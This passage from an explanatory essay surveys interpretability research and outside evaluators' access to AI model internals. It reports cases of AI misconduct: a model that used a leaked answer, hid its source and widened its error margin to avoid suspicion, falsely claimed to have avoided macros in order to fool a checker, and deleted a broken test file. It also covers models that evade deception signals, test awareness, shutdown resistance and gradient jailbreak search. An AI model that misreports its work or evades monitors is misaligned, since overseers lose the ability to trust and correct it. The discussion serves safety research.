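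A model that is easier to understand isn't always simpler. ARC's handmade network for lists of ten numbers has 22 hidden neurons, more than the 16 in the trained network, and sparse transformers are far less efficient than dense ones. So a model may have an explanation even if it has no smaller equivalent.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. In 2023, for example, DeepMind researchers spent months studying a circuit in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, but the parts they identified worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. In 2026, Drori's circuits failed in a similar way on new sentences, although his models were far smaller.

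Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford University, disagrees with people who think meaningful interpretability is impossible. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) observes that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. He argues that they should be much easier to understand than living things, and that biologists aren't deterred by the difficulty of their task.

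He is right that AI researchers have an enormous practical advantage. They can read every number in a network, repeat an experiment exactly and change one activation at a time, which nobody can do with the atmosphere or a brain. But ARC had the same advantages with its network of 432 parameters and still couldn't fully explain it. People also don't design networks the way they design bridges. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that developers design the rules of training but not the behaviours that emerge. And biologists have learned a lot without a complete account of any organism, so the comparison is a better argument for useful partial understanding than for Gao's larger goal.

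Once a network acts in the world, its behavior also depends on its environment. *The limited upside of interpretability*, a post from 2022, argues that the most efficient way to predict a complex agent may be to run it in its actual environment. One reader replied that some important facts might be much easier to predict than the details. For example, anyone who roughly knows how the chess program AlphaZero works can predict that it will win, even though nobody can predict its every move without running it. Whether a model would betray its users may also be easier to predict than the details of its behavior. If so, researchers might not need to understand the model completely to find out, which would help Hendrycks's approach as much as Gao's.

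### Signals that a model may learn to evade

Another argument for deeper understanding is that training against an internal signal can make the signal unreliable. If developers train a model until a signal of deception disappears, they may have removed the deception, or they may have taught the model to represent it in a way the signal misses, much as OpenAI's models learned to keep their intent to cheat out of their written reasoning.

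One commenter on Gao's essay thinks pragmatic interpretability can only be so useful, because the more developers use a signal to shape a model, the more they favor models that evade it. Developers can slow this by using the signal only to choose between training methods, without training on it directly.

The commenter expects ambitious interpretability to have much greater potential. Developers who understood why a model was deceptive could correct the cause instead of training away the symptom. A thorough account of the model's computation might also be harder to evade than a single signal, even if training put the same pressure on both.

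The commenter offers no experiment to support this, and the argument seems to depend on how completely researchers understand the model. If they can explain only half of it, training might move the deception into the other half. The argument is therefore a better reason to seek a full account than to trust the existing partial ones.

### From small models to frontier models

Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to build frontier models with their method. They would like to build a series of interpretable models up to the ability of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and look for patterns that also occur in larger dense models. Alternatively, they could train a sparse model to match a frontier model on a narrow range of inputs, such as those involving deception. In his essay, Gao suggests starting with an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, which would teach researchers a lot about how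 to make an interpretable GPT-2.

Most of this depends on whether sparse and dense models work in similar ways. The failure on long lists suggests that they sometimes do. The two kinds of model also predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random starts. But models can make the same mistakes for different reasons. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in ordinary language models can describe circuits as sparsely as SAE units can, so researchers may sometimes be able to study ordinary models directly instead of building sparse ones.

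The method also may not be able to handle the behaviours that worry people. Commenting on Gao's announcement of the paper, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, pointed out that the circuitry for a model's high-level goals presumably involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large, and think people may need automated interpreters to understand them. They also accept that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, which would limit the whole effort to understand models fully.

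Researchers who expect the results to carry over can still disagree about whether this will happen soon enough. The commenter who made the argument about hiding thinks a research direction is promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of work, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Someone who expects dangerous systems within two or three years, and doubts that AI will speed up interpretability enough, has good reason to work on something else.

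Though optimistic, Potts says that most gains in safety so far seem to have come from behavioural tests, adjustments to training and good software design. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely for now on large teams of people and AI systems trying to expose its weaknesses. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

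## Models trained to put activations into words

Gao and colleagues expect that people may need automated help with large circuits. Other researchers train a language model to describe activations in English instead of analysing circuits. AuditBench included one such model, called an activation verbaliser, and Anthropic used one to look for unspoken test awareness in Claude Mythos Preview. Checking whether a verbaliser's description is true is much harder than reading it.

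### A round trip through text

Nobody has a list of what an activation really contains, so researchers can't train a verbaliser on correct descriptions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, get around this by training a second model to check the first. The verbaliser takes an activation h from one layer of the target model and writes an explanation z. The second model, the reconstructor, sees only the explanation and tries to rebuild the activation. Both start as copies of the target model, and training minimises

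loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have the same kind of reconstruction error, but here up to 500 tokens of English replace the list of active units. The two models together are a natural language autoencoder, or NLA.

At each training step, the verbaliser writes explanations of activations and the reconstructor turns them back into activations. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring its output closer to the true activations, and makes the verbaliser more likely to write the kind of explanation that led to a close match. Suppose an activation comes from a letter about a funeral. If "an informal letter about a death" gives a closer match than "an informal letter", the verbaliser becomes more likely to mention the death.

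This loss does not require readable English, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstruction kept improving. The researchers therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be thinking at the end of a passage, and used its summaries to prepare both models. They also added a penalty to help keep the explanations readable. The pair explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variance after this preparation and 60 to 80 per cent after the main training.

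The team tested the explanations on five tasks with known answers, such as inferring a user's occupation. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly (from 83 to 86 per cent on one classification task, for example). The researchers acknowledge that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tasks. The tests therefore show that training improves the verbaliser, but they don't measure how much reading activations helps beyond reading the text.

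### Explanations as clues

A bug in Claude Opus 4.6 better illustrates what a verbaliser can add. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one transcript, the verbaliser's explanations kept mentioning Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The model seemed to have inferred that the user's first language was Russian.

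This made the researchers suspect that some prompts in the training data had been translated into English while their replies were left in the original language, and they found examples of this. The examples showed the fault without anyone having to trust the verbaliser. A search for replies in a different language from their prompts might also have found the fault, but someone would have had to think of running it.

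Researchers can also use the reconstructor to test an explanation by changing it. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had to give a random odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations, converted both versions into activations, and used the difference as a steering vector. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than it did with a random vector. This is evidence that the explanation captured something the model used, although the original behaviour was fragile and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

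Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also measured unspoken test awareness in Opus 4.6. They took explanations at 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the model as aware if any explanation referred to a test. By this measure, the model was aware in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 it never mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives a rate of 26 per cent on a popular set of programming problems and under 1 per cent in ordinary use.

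Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the team checked whether the measure moved in the right direction. It rose when they steered the model towards test awareness and fell when they steered away from it. It also tended to fall when they rewrote prompts to look realistic, for example by turning an exam question about a chemical into a message from someone who had just made it in a lab. The measure can still miss a lot of test awareness. On a blackmail test, it detected less than the model expressed openly, partly because 50 tokens were a small sample of a long answer.

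A simpler method would be to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the verbaliser because a follow-up question lets the model work out something it hadn't noticed at the time, and because the model may not answer honestly. Both reasons are plausible, but we can't know how much the verbaliser adds without comparing the two methods.

### The hidden objective without the training data

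The NLA team returned to the model organism that exploits the supposed biases of reward models. In the original audits, every successful team had the training data, so it was hard to tell how much the internals had helped. The NLA researchers trained the verbaliser on general text that included none of the documents about reward models. They then gave the verbaliser to an auditing agent that could also talk to the model.

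Without access to the training data, agents with the verbaliser identified the objective in 12 to 15 per cent of runs, according to Anthropic. Agents without it succeeded in less than 3 per cent, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then read explanations that described this as exploiting a known bias. The verbaliser helped agents connect such habits to their common cause but did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

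This is better evidence that internals are useful than the first audit provided, but the agents still failed in at least 85 per cent of runs. When they could search just the early training documents, they did well, and adding the verbaliser did not help. The choice of layer also helped. The team read from a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias, and verbalisers trained on a later layer did not mention reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would have no earlier work to guide that choice and might have to train several verbalisers.

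The information may also have come from the verbaliser rather than from the activations. The verbaliser started as a copy of the flawed model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the biases. It could have drawn on that knowledge when an activation merely suggested chocolate. This may not matter much to an auditor, since the knowledge belongs to the model under investigation either way. But it does matter if the explanation is supposed to describe what the model was thinking at a particular moment. Giving the same verbaliser activations from an ordinary version of the model would help show which source it used.

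### Claude Mythos Preview and the leaked answer

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a case in which an early version of the model had instructions not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, the model wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. It submitted that number without saying where it came from, and widened the margin of error to make the result look less suspicious.

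After the leak, the verbaliser's text included "I now know the true value is 0.917". While the model was choosing the margin of error, the text included "I need to avoid looking like I knew the ground truth". The session record supports this reading because it contains the search, the leaked number and the widened margin. The model also wrote in its reasoning that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

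The verbaliser's reading was therefore probably right. The blog Astral Codex Ten correctly stresses that the verbaliser read the activations and not the chain of thought, but a monitor that read only the chain of thought could have raised the same alarm, because the model had written out the most incriminating part there. The internals may have helped more in judging whether the model meant to find the answer. No worrying SAE units were active when it wrote the broad search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident.

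The internals were more informative when the model said nothing about its motives. In another task, it had to avoid macros, which are small programs inside a document. It used them anyway and added a line to its script claiming it hadn't. The verbaliser described this line as a trick to mislead an automated checker, though the model never mentioned being graded. Anyone who read the script could still see that the line was false. Anthropic did not test whether thoughts about a grader caused the model to write the line.

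In a third case, the model deleted a test file that it had broken. The verbaliser's explanations mentioned grading at about 10 per cent of tokens, but no SAE unit for grading was active. The researchers were inclined to trust the explanations because grading came up so often, and they suspected that their SAE was too small to have learned the concept. Their reading is plausible because the instructions mentioned a reward, but a verbaliser that had learned to associate coding tasks with grading would also mention grading often.

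### Training on questions and on behaviour

Two projects from December 2025 use different training signals. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models called oracles to answer questions about activations, using about a million examples with known answers. Some examples were questions about the instructions a chatbot had received, some were yes-or-no questions such as whether a review was positive, and the rest had the oracle predict the words before or after the activations.

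The team tested the oracles on the secret-keeping models of Cywiński and colleagues. An oracle named the secret word in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier internal method. For the encoded instructions, the scores were 59 and 52 per cent. The oracles matched or beat the best behavioural method on two of the three kinds of secret. The oracles had not been trained on activations from a model with a secret, so what they learned generalised beyond their training tasks.

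A high score can still be misleading, because an oracle can rebuild the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out this problem. If the oracle recovers the phrase "home to Lyon", it can guess the user is French, even if the target model never drew that conclusion. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) raises a similar doubt about the standard benchmarks mentioned earlier. The secret words are a better test because they don't appear in the text.

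To make the answers easier to trace, Steinhardt's group at Transluce put a bottleneck between the activations and the model that answers questions (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Predictive Concept Decoders*). An encoder reduces the activation at each token to 16 concepts out of 32,768. A decoder, a modified copy of the target model, receives only these concepts and is trained to predict the text that follows. After this training on ordinary web text, the researchers taught the decoder to answer questions about what the target model believed about its users.

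The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't tailor its concepts to a particular answer. An investigator can also check which concepts the decoder received. For example, when the target model refused a harmful request, it usually gave the user's safety as its reason, while the decoder named legal liability. Concepts with labels about liability were active, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that liability influenced the refusal.

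Huang and colleagues tested both halves of the system. They measured how well the concepts' labels predicted when the concepts would be active, and they tested the decoder on user attributes it wasn't trained on, on jailbreaks, and on hints that the target model had used but not mentioned. The bottleneck made answers worse on some of the harder tasks, so making answers traceable can reduce their quality.

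### Steinhardt's case for scale

Steinhardt thinks projects like this can avoid the choice between Gao's ambitions and Nanda's pragmatism. He proposes finding a task that an AI assistant can only do well if it has learned something important about another model's internal structure. For example, the assistant might have to predict the results of an intervention or find the neurons that switch a behaviour on. Researchers can check these answers automatically, so they can train the assistant on very large amounts of data without first labelling what each activation means.

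He expects the assistant, given enough data and computing power, to become much better than people at understanding that particular model. The main objection to full understanding was that no person can hold all the detail, but the assistant could. People would extract its knowledge through a bottleneck, such as a short list of concepts, or by rewarding it for claims they can test. On this view, sparse features are valuable because people can inspect them, whether or not they solve superposition. Logical formulas might later replace lists of concepts, since formulas can also show how the concepts combine.

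The strongest part of this argument is that the training signal can come from the model's actual behaviour. A prediction about what a model will do next can be checked against what it does, whereas a plausible label for an SAE unit may be wrong. But an assistant can predict behaviour without explaining it. For example, it can predict a refusal from the word "explosives" without identifying what in the model produces the refusal. Training on behaviour also covers only what someone can observe, and the most dangerous behaviour may be too rare to appear in the data.

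### Details that are not there

Verbalisers often produce false claims about a text. For a text about Korean historical records, one verbaliser's output named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rate of such false claims substantial, and found that it stayed roughly flat during training. Claims were more often true when they concerned a general theme rather than a specific detail, or when they recurred at neighbouring tokens. The verbaliser flagged test awareness in 2 of 50 real programming sessions, which gives a rough false-alarm rate, though both sessions turned out to be about designing evaluations.

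These checks work because researchers can compare the claims with the original text. If a verbaliser writes that a model is worried about being graded, researchers have nothing to compare that claim with. The rules about themes and repetition may carry over to such claims, but nobody can confirm this in the same way.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) reports that standard training on three families of open models made explanations more useful but also added more and more unsupported details. Chen's alternative scores an explanation by how well it predicts the range of activations that would fit it, instead of a single activation. This kept the gains in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported details, so at least some of the problem seems fixable.

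Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the reconstruction test rewards text for identifying an activation, which a false description can do. Similarly, if someone points out "the man in the corner drinking champagne", the listener may find the right man even if his glass contains cider.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured how much a false claim in an explanation affects reconstruction. A stand-in for the reconstructor had to match each explanation to one of 40 activations. It was right 95.0 per cent of the time with the original explanations and 94.9 per cent after the researchers made one claim in each false. The false claim increased the error by 0.06 degrees, compared with 23.86 degrees for an explanation of a different activation.

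One reason is geometrical. Suppose a reconstruction already misses the true activation by 10 units, and a false claim shifts it by 1 unit at right angles to that miss. The new error is

√(10² + 1²) ≈ 10.05

The reconstruction has moved by 1 unit, but the error has grown by only 0.05. In the experiment, the shift was almost at right angles to the existing error. Training a verbaliser to reduce this error therefore does very little to make it get any single detail right, even whether a model intends to deceive someone.

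The verbaliser and reconstructor can also learn to rely on falsehoods. In an artificial setting with known answers, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that pairs trained together developed private codes, meaning false statements that the reconstruction depended on. The share of statements that counted as grounded exceeded the share that were true by 30 to 80 percentage points.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes in their own verbalisers. Shuffling an explanation, paraphrasing it or translating it into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse. This is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording. But if a verbaliser and its reconstructor had learned to use "a letter from Paris" whenever the user was sad, the French translation would still mention Paris, so the code would still work.

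### Checking one black box with another

An SAE unit or a probe applies a simple operation to an activation, so researchers can see which numbers produced the reading, but they can't do this with a verbaliser because it is as complicated as the model it describes. Verbaliser developers acknowledge that the text it produces might go beyond what the activation contains. They usually treat the text as a source of hypotheses and look for independent evidence before relying on it.

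A verbaliser that starts as a copy of its target may also share the target's blind spots. Astral Codex Ten says there are obvious holes in a plan to ask a copy of a model whether the original is plotting something. Anthropic's researchers hope that training on reconstruction might make the copy report honestly even where the original would lie. Using a different model as the verbaliser might help, but that model may understand the target less well. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* reports an attempt to have a Ministral model describe activations from Llama 3, which showed that this approach still needs work.

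Even an honest model would leave out any information it can't put into words. A model with a hidden trigger may be unable to describe the trigger, even though other methods can detect it in the activations. The character counts that the Jacobian lens missed are a harmless example of quantities that models use but don't put into words.

The blogger Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, thinks NLAs illustrate a general problem with pragmatic interpretability. Working with internals takes extra effort, and researchers then have to compete with behavioural methods that don't require it. Projects continue only if they improve a metric, whether or not anyone has learned how the model works. Yogesh argues that NLAs may neither help anyone understand the model nor improve the metric, because nobody can trace an explanation to its source in the activation and the verbaliser can invent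 the thoughts that a monitor is looking for. Yogesh wants researchers to commit either to understanding models or to improving the metric.

The complaint about understanding is largely fair. The NLA team itself says that verbalisers can't currently show what algorithm a model uses. The evidence on their practical value is more mixed. Verbalisers have not shown a clear advantage over the best behavioural methods, and on AuditBench an earlier kind did worse on average than plain text completion with a helper. But a tool can be useful without outperforming other methods on a benchmark or explaining a mechanism. In the case of the Russian replies, the verbaliser gave the researchers an idea they could check in the training data.

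### Whether interpreters will keep up

The main disagreement is over whether interpretability tools will improve as fast as the models they are used to study. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow. Steinhardt's approach gives a reason to expect that tools can keep up, because an interpreter made from a copy of a stronger model starts with that model's abilities.

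Among three verbalisers for Claude models, the one for Opus 4.6 did best on four of five tests, though differences between the models make the comparison hard to interpret. Karvonen and colleagues found that adding more kinds of training data usually improved their oracles, and the full mixture worked best in 10 of 12 combinations of model and test.

More training has not always helped. The concepts in Transluce's decoder stopped improving much after about 100 million tokens, a small amount for a language model. SAEs trained on the same data, with more units active at once, overtook them. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found ways to reduce false claims, but also found that long training made NLAs worse at some auditing tasks after an early improvement. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles*, the largest gains will probably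 come from a better training task that needs no labels, if researchers can find one.

The computing that interpreters require could also limit their use. Training an oracle for a model with 70 billion weights took 90 hours on one advanced chip. The main training of an NLA for a model with 27 billion weights took a day and a half on 16 chips, or 576 chip-hours. Using an NLA also takes a lot of computing, since it writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Running it on every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce 5 million tokens of explanation, which a person or another model would then have to read. Running probes on everything a model does takes far less computing.

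Investing in interpreters now makes sense for a researcher who expects better training tasks and cheaper computing to solve these problems, even though interpreters currently invent details. A researcher who thinks training rewards plausible text more than true text would expect a stronger interpreter to make more convincing mistakes. To settle this, researchers would need to know whether false claims about a model's reasoning become rarer as the interpreter and the model it describes both grow, which higher scores on current tasks would not show. So far, they can measure this only where they already know what the model is hiding.

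## Who is allowed to see inside a model

Anthropic's researchers ran nearly all the experiments on Claude's internals described so far. Outsiders could not have repeated them without the company's help, because Anthropic controls every computer that holds the weights. Outside evaluators, who check developers' safety claims, can use only methods that work with the access a developer gives them. The only team that failed to find the hidden objective in the blind audit described earlier had no access to the model's weights, and many outside evaluators also lack such access.

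### From outputs to weights

In 2023 a team at the Alignment Research Center tested GPT-4 before its release. The team later became METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates frontier models. It thought that to judge GPT-4's risky capabilities reliably, it would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning, meaning further training on chosen examples. Fine-tuning can help because a model may refuse a dangerous request that it is able to carry out. A tester who can only prompt the model may see just the refusal, but fine-tuning may remove the refusal and let the tester measure the ability.

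In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues made the general case for giving auditors more access to models. At the time, auditors usually had only black-box access. With white-box access to a model's weights, activations and gradients, they could attack the model more effectively, study its internals and fine-tune it. The paper also describes outside-the-box access to training data, code, documentation and the results of internal tests, which helps auditors decide what to look for.

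Access to gradients makes white-box attacks stronger. A gradient measures how a small change to each number in the input or the model would affect the output. Suppose a tester is looking for 20 tokens that will make a model comply with a harmful request when appended to it. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are about a million ways to change one of the 20. A tester who sees only outputs has to try these changes one by one, but a tester with gradients can roughly estimate the effects of all million in one calculation and then try only the most promising few hundred.

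Gradient attacks and fine-tuning don't require anyone to understand a feature, so someone who doubts that interpretability works can still accept much of this argument. The argument also doesn't measure how much white-box access helps. An auditor with white-box access can do everything a black-box auditor can and more, but on AuditBench two years later, the extra tools for reading activations usually added little.

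### What the European code requires

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out how developers of general-purpose AI can meet their duties under the European Union's AI Act. Developers may comply in other ways, as ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The chapter on safety and security applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models, according to the European Commission.

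This chapter does cover internals. Developers who sign it must give evaluation teams adequate access to the model, including "as appropriate" its activations, gradients, chains of thought and logits (the scores the model turns into token probabilities). They must also provide the version with the fewest safeguards. The same rules apply to access for independent external evaluators.

Weights are not on the list, although it ends with an open category of other technical details. An evaluator can train a probe or a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without the weights, using only activations. Steering requires changing the activations while the model runs, and it's unclear from the list whether access includes that. The chapter mentions fine-tuning as a way to bring out a model's abilities, and a developer can fine-tune a model on an evaluator's examples without handing over the weights.

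Much depends on the word "appropriate" in "as appropriate", which the chapter defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. A developer who thinks prompting works just as well could argue that access to activations is not necessary. The evaluator would then need evidence that internals add something on frontier models, which is hard to produce without access to those internals.

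A developer doesn't need external evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it searches properly and finds nobody qualified. When it does use them, it has to give them enough time, and the chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. That would be plenty for training a probe, but it might be barely enough for a verbaliser on an unfamiliar model, since Anthropic's team relied on earlier work to choose a layer.

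The European Commission was due to gain powers to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models from 2 August 2026, including the power to request access to a model. A regulator may therefore be able to require access that an independent researcher can only ask for.

### Employee-like access

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised that his company would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. They would check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether Anthropic follows its stated practices, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

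The published commitment covered safety practices, incidents, and the alignment of models and training processes, but did not specifically mention activations or weights. An employee who studies alignment at Anthropic may well use both, so how much the promise helps with work on internals depends on which employee's access the evaluator is supposed to have.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had begun to receive this access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six METR researchers got company computers, office space and internal tools equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly dispute the redactions.

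Customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture remain off limits. The lack of architectural details hinders circuit tracing more than probing. A researcher can train a probe with labeled activations and little knowledge of how the model computed them, but tracing a circuit requires knowing which components exist and how they connect. Someone with METR's access might therefore be able to do much of what Nanda recommends but little of what Gao hopes for.

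OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in November. The arrangements at the two companies differ widely:

| Evaluator and developer | What the evaluator works with | Kind of access |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Documents |
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | The unredacted risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Documents |
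| METR at OpenAI | Samples from saved copies of a model in training, transcripts, monitoring records | Outputs and records |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models and saved copies, training data, flagged behaviour | Models to test and training information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, transcripts, internal alignment tests | Outputs and raw chains of thought |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models during training | Internals |
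| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Systems and tools similar to those of Anthropic's risk staff | Employee-like, without the architecture |

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the work of SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026) describes the March review. Reviews like these can cover much more than the public sees. For another Anthropic report, METR received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). But a reviewer who works from documents checks the developer's reasoning and evidence without collecting new evidence from the model.

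The saved copies in the table are called checkpoints. METR's agreement with OpenAI covers sampling them, which means running them and reading what they write. Although a checkpoint is a set of weights, sampling it is a behavioural method and doesn't involve examining its internals. It is still a better method than most outsiders have, because METR can see when in training a bad habit appeared.

Of OpenAI's four assessors, Goodfire, an interpretability company, has the clearest access to internals and is the only one whose main task is to analyse them. It works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, although it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes Goodfire's help but thinks it looks a lot like contract work. The other three assessors focus on independent checks.

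Transluce, Steinhardt's lab, will work mainly with outputs and documents in its pilot with OpenAI. The terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give it six weeks of access to raw chains of thought and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they don't mention activations or weights. Transluce can use some of its own tools on the models, and it can ask for more access and publish what OpenAI refused. It is not allowed to publish results about the internal-only models. Transluce writes that this arrangement is not comparable to employee-like access.

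Critics of OpenAI's programme have complained more about limited access to employees than about access to the model's activations. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She argued that employees can tell evaluators what they have missed. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

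METR likewise stresses code and infrastructure, including training code, in its description of ideal access, quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Casper and colleagues would call this outside-the-box access. It can matter more than access to internals: auditing agents that had the training documents gained nothing from a verbaliser. An evaluator who had to choose might reasonably prefer a long conversation with the engineers who trained a model over a dictionary of its features.

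### Why developers hold back

Developers have a strong reason to guard weights, because a thief who copies them has the model permanently and can train away its safeguards. The same European chapter that requires access for evaluators also requires developers to encrypt unreleased weights, keep a register of every copy and limit how many people can access them.

Attackers can also target evaluators. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later they systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but a developer could fairly ask what might have happened if METR had been storing a frontier model.

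This is a good argument against sending evaluators the weights, but not against letting them study internals. Casper and colleagues proposed letting evaluators run their methods on a model without being able to copy it. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) examines how to protect both sides during remote evaluations. For example, an evaluator could send the developer labelled texts for a probe. The developer's system would compute the activations, train the probe and return only the probe's scores. The evaluator would have to trust that the system had used the right model, which is one reason to let evaluators work on site.

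Commercial secrecy is harder to get around. Anthropic writes that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The same details can be important for judging risk, which has led to disputes between developers and evaluators, according to CNA.

Activations themselves reveal some confidential information. For instance, an activation is a list of numbers whose length equals the width of the layer, a detail of the architecture. If Anthropic applied its exclusion strictly, it could not show METR a raw activation, though it could still show a probe's output.

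Secrecy also limits what the public can learn from evaluators who are given access. In November 2026 METR published a study of Anthropic, conducted under an earlier arrangement, which found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. Anthropic redacted much of the study. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that details about the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

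His reason is plausible, but the company that gives it also benefits from the secrecy. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, deals with part of this problem. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. However, OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. In December, Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* concluded that both companies had fallen short of employee-like access because even well-meaning developers have intellectual property to protect.

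### Working on open models instead

Researchers without access to a commercial model's internals can study open-weight models, which anyone can download. They can read every activation, retrain the model and publish without asking permission. The Gemma and Llama models in earlier sections are open-weight.

Released tools make this work cheaper. In December 2025 Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and related tools for its open Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion weights. A university group can use these SAEs without paying to train its own.

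Open models also trail the best closed models by only about four months, according to a May 2026 estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. If a method that uses a model's internals works on any sufficiently capable model, outsiders don't have to wait long to try it.

Two models with similar test scores can work differently inside. Their developers may have used different architectures, data or reinforcement learning methods, and whether a model recognizes tests or tends to cheat may depend on those choices. An open model may also have learned to imitate a closed model's answers without learning the internal processes that produced them.

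The experiments described earlier give mixed evidence on whether findings from one model hold in another. The units for counting positions appeared in open models as well as in Claude, but the behavioural techniques that sometimes exposed the hidden objective in the original model revealed almost nothing in the Llama version.

Outsiders can test whether some findings from open models apply to a closed model without seeing its internals. If a circuit in an open model implies that the model will fail on a certain kind of input, they can try that input on the closed model. A failure would be some evidence that the closed model works similarly, though it might fail for another reason. This approach works best for mechanisms that cause distinctive mistakes. It is less useful for a deception probe, because outsiders can't read the corresponding activations in the closed model.

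### What people with access see first

Access also affects which problems researchers notice. Nanda writes that having a model that showed severe test awareness in practice was critical to the Sonnet 4.5 work. Anthropic's researchers had that model before its release. An outsider who tried the same steering vectors on an older open model might have found little awareness to suppress and concluded that the method was useless.

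Nanda's team at Google DeepMind advises researchers to choose problems by comparative advantage, and counts skill in working with internals among its own advantages. It also says that other researchers know their own situations best. A researcher who follows this advice inside a company, with a new model to examine, will often choose to study internals, while one who can only send prompts and read outputs will not, even if the two agree about how well probes work.

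Researchers at one developer are outsiders to all the others, so the team's access depends on the model. It could have examined the internals of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not those of OpenAI's Codex models.

Model organisms reduce this disadvantage. Nanda points out that researchers can train open models on synthetic documents to give them test awareness or hidden goals, and so study these problems before they arise naturally in open models. Researchers still have to know which problem to plant, and the developer often knows first. One exception is the resistance to shutdown, which Palisade Research, an outside group, found by studying behaviour alone.

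### Leverage for a developer, a regulator or an outsider

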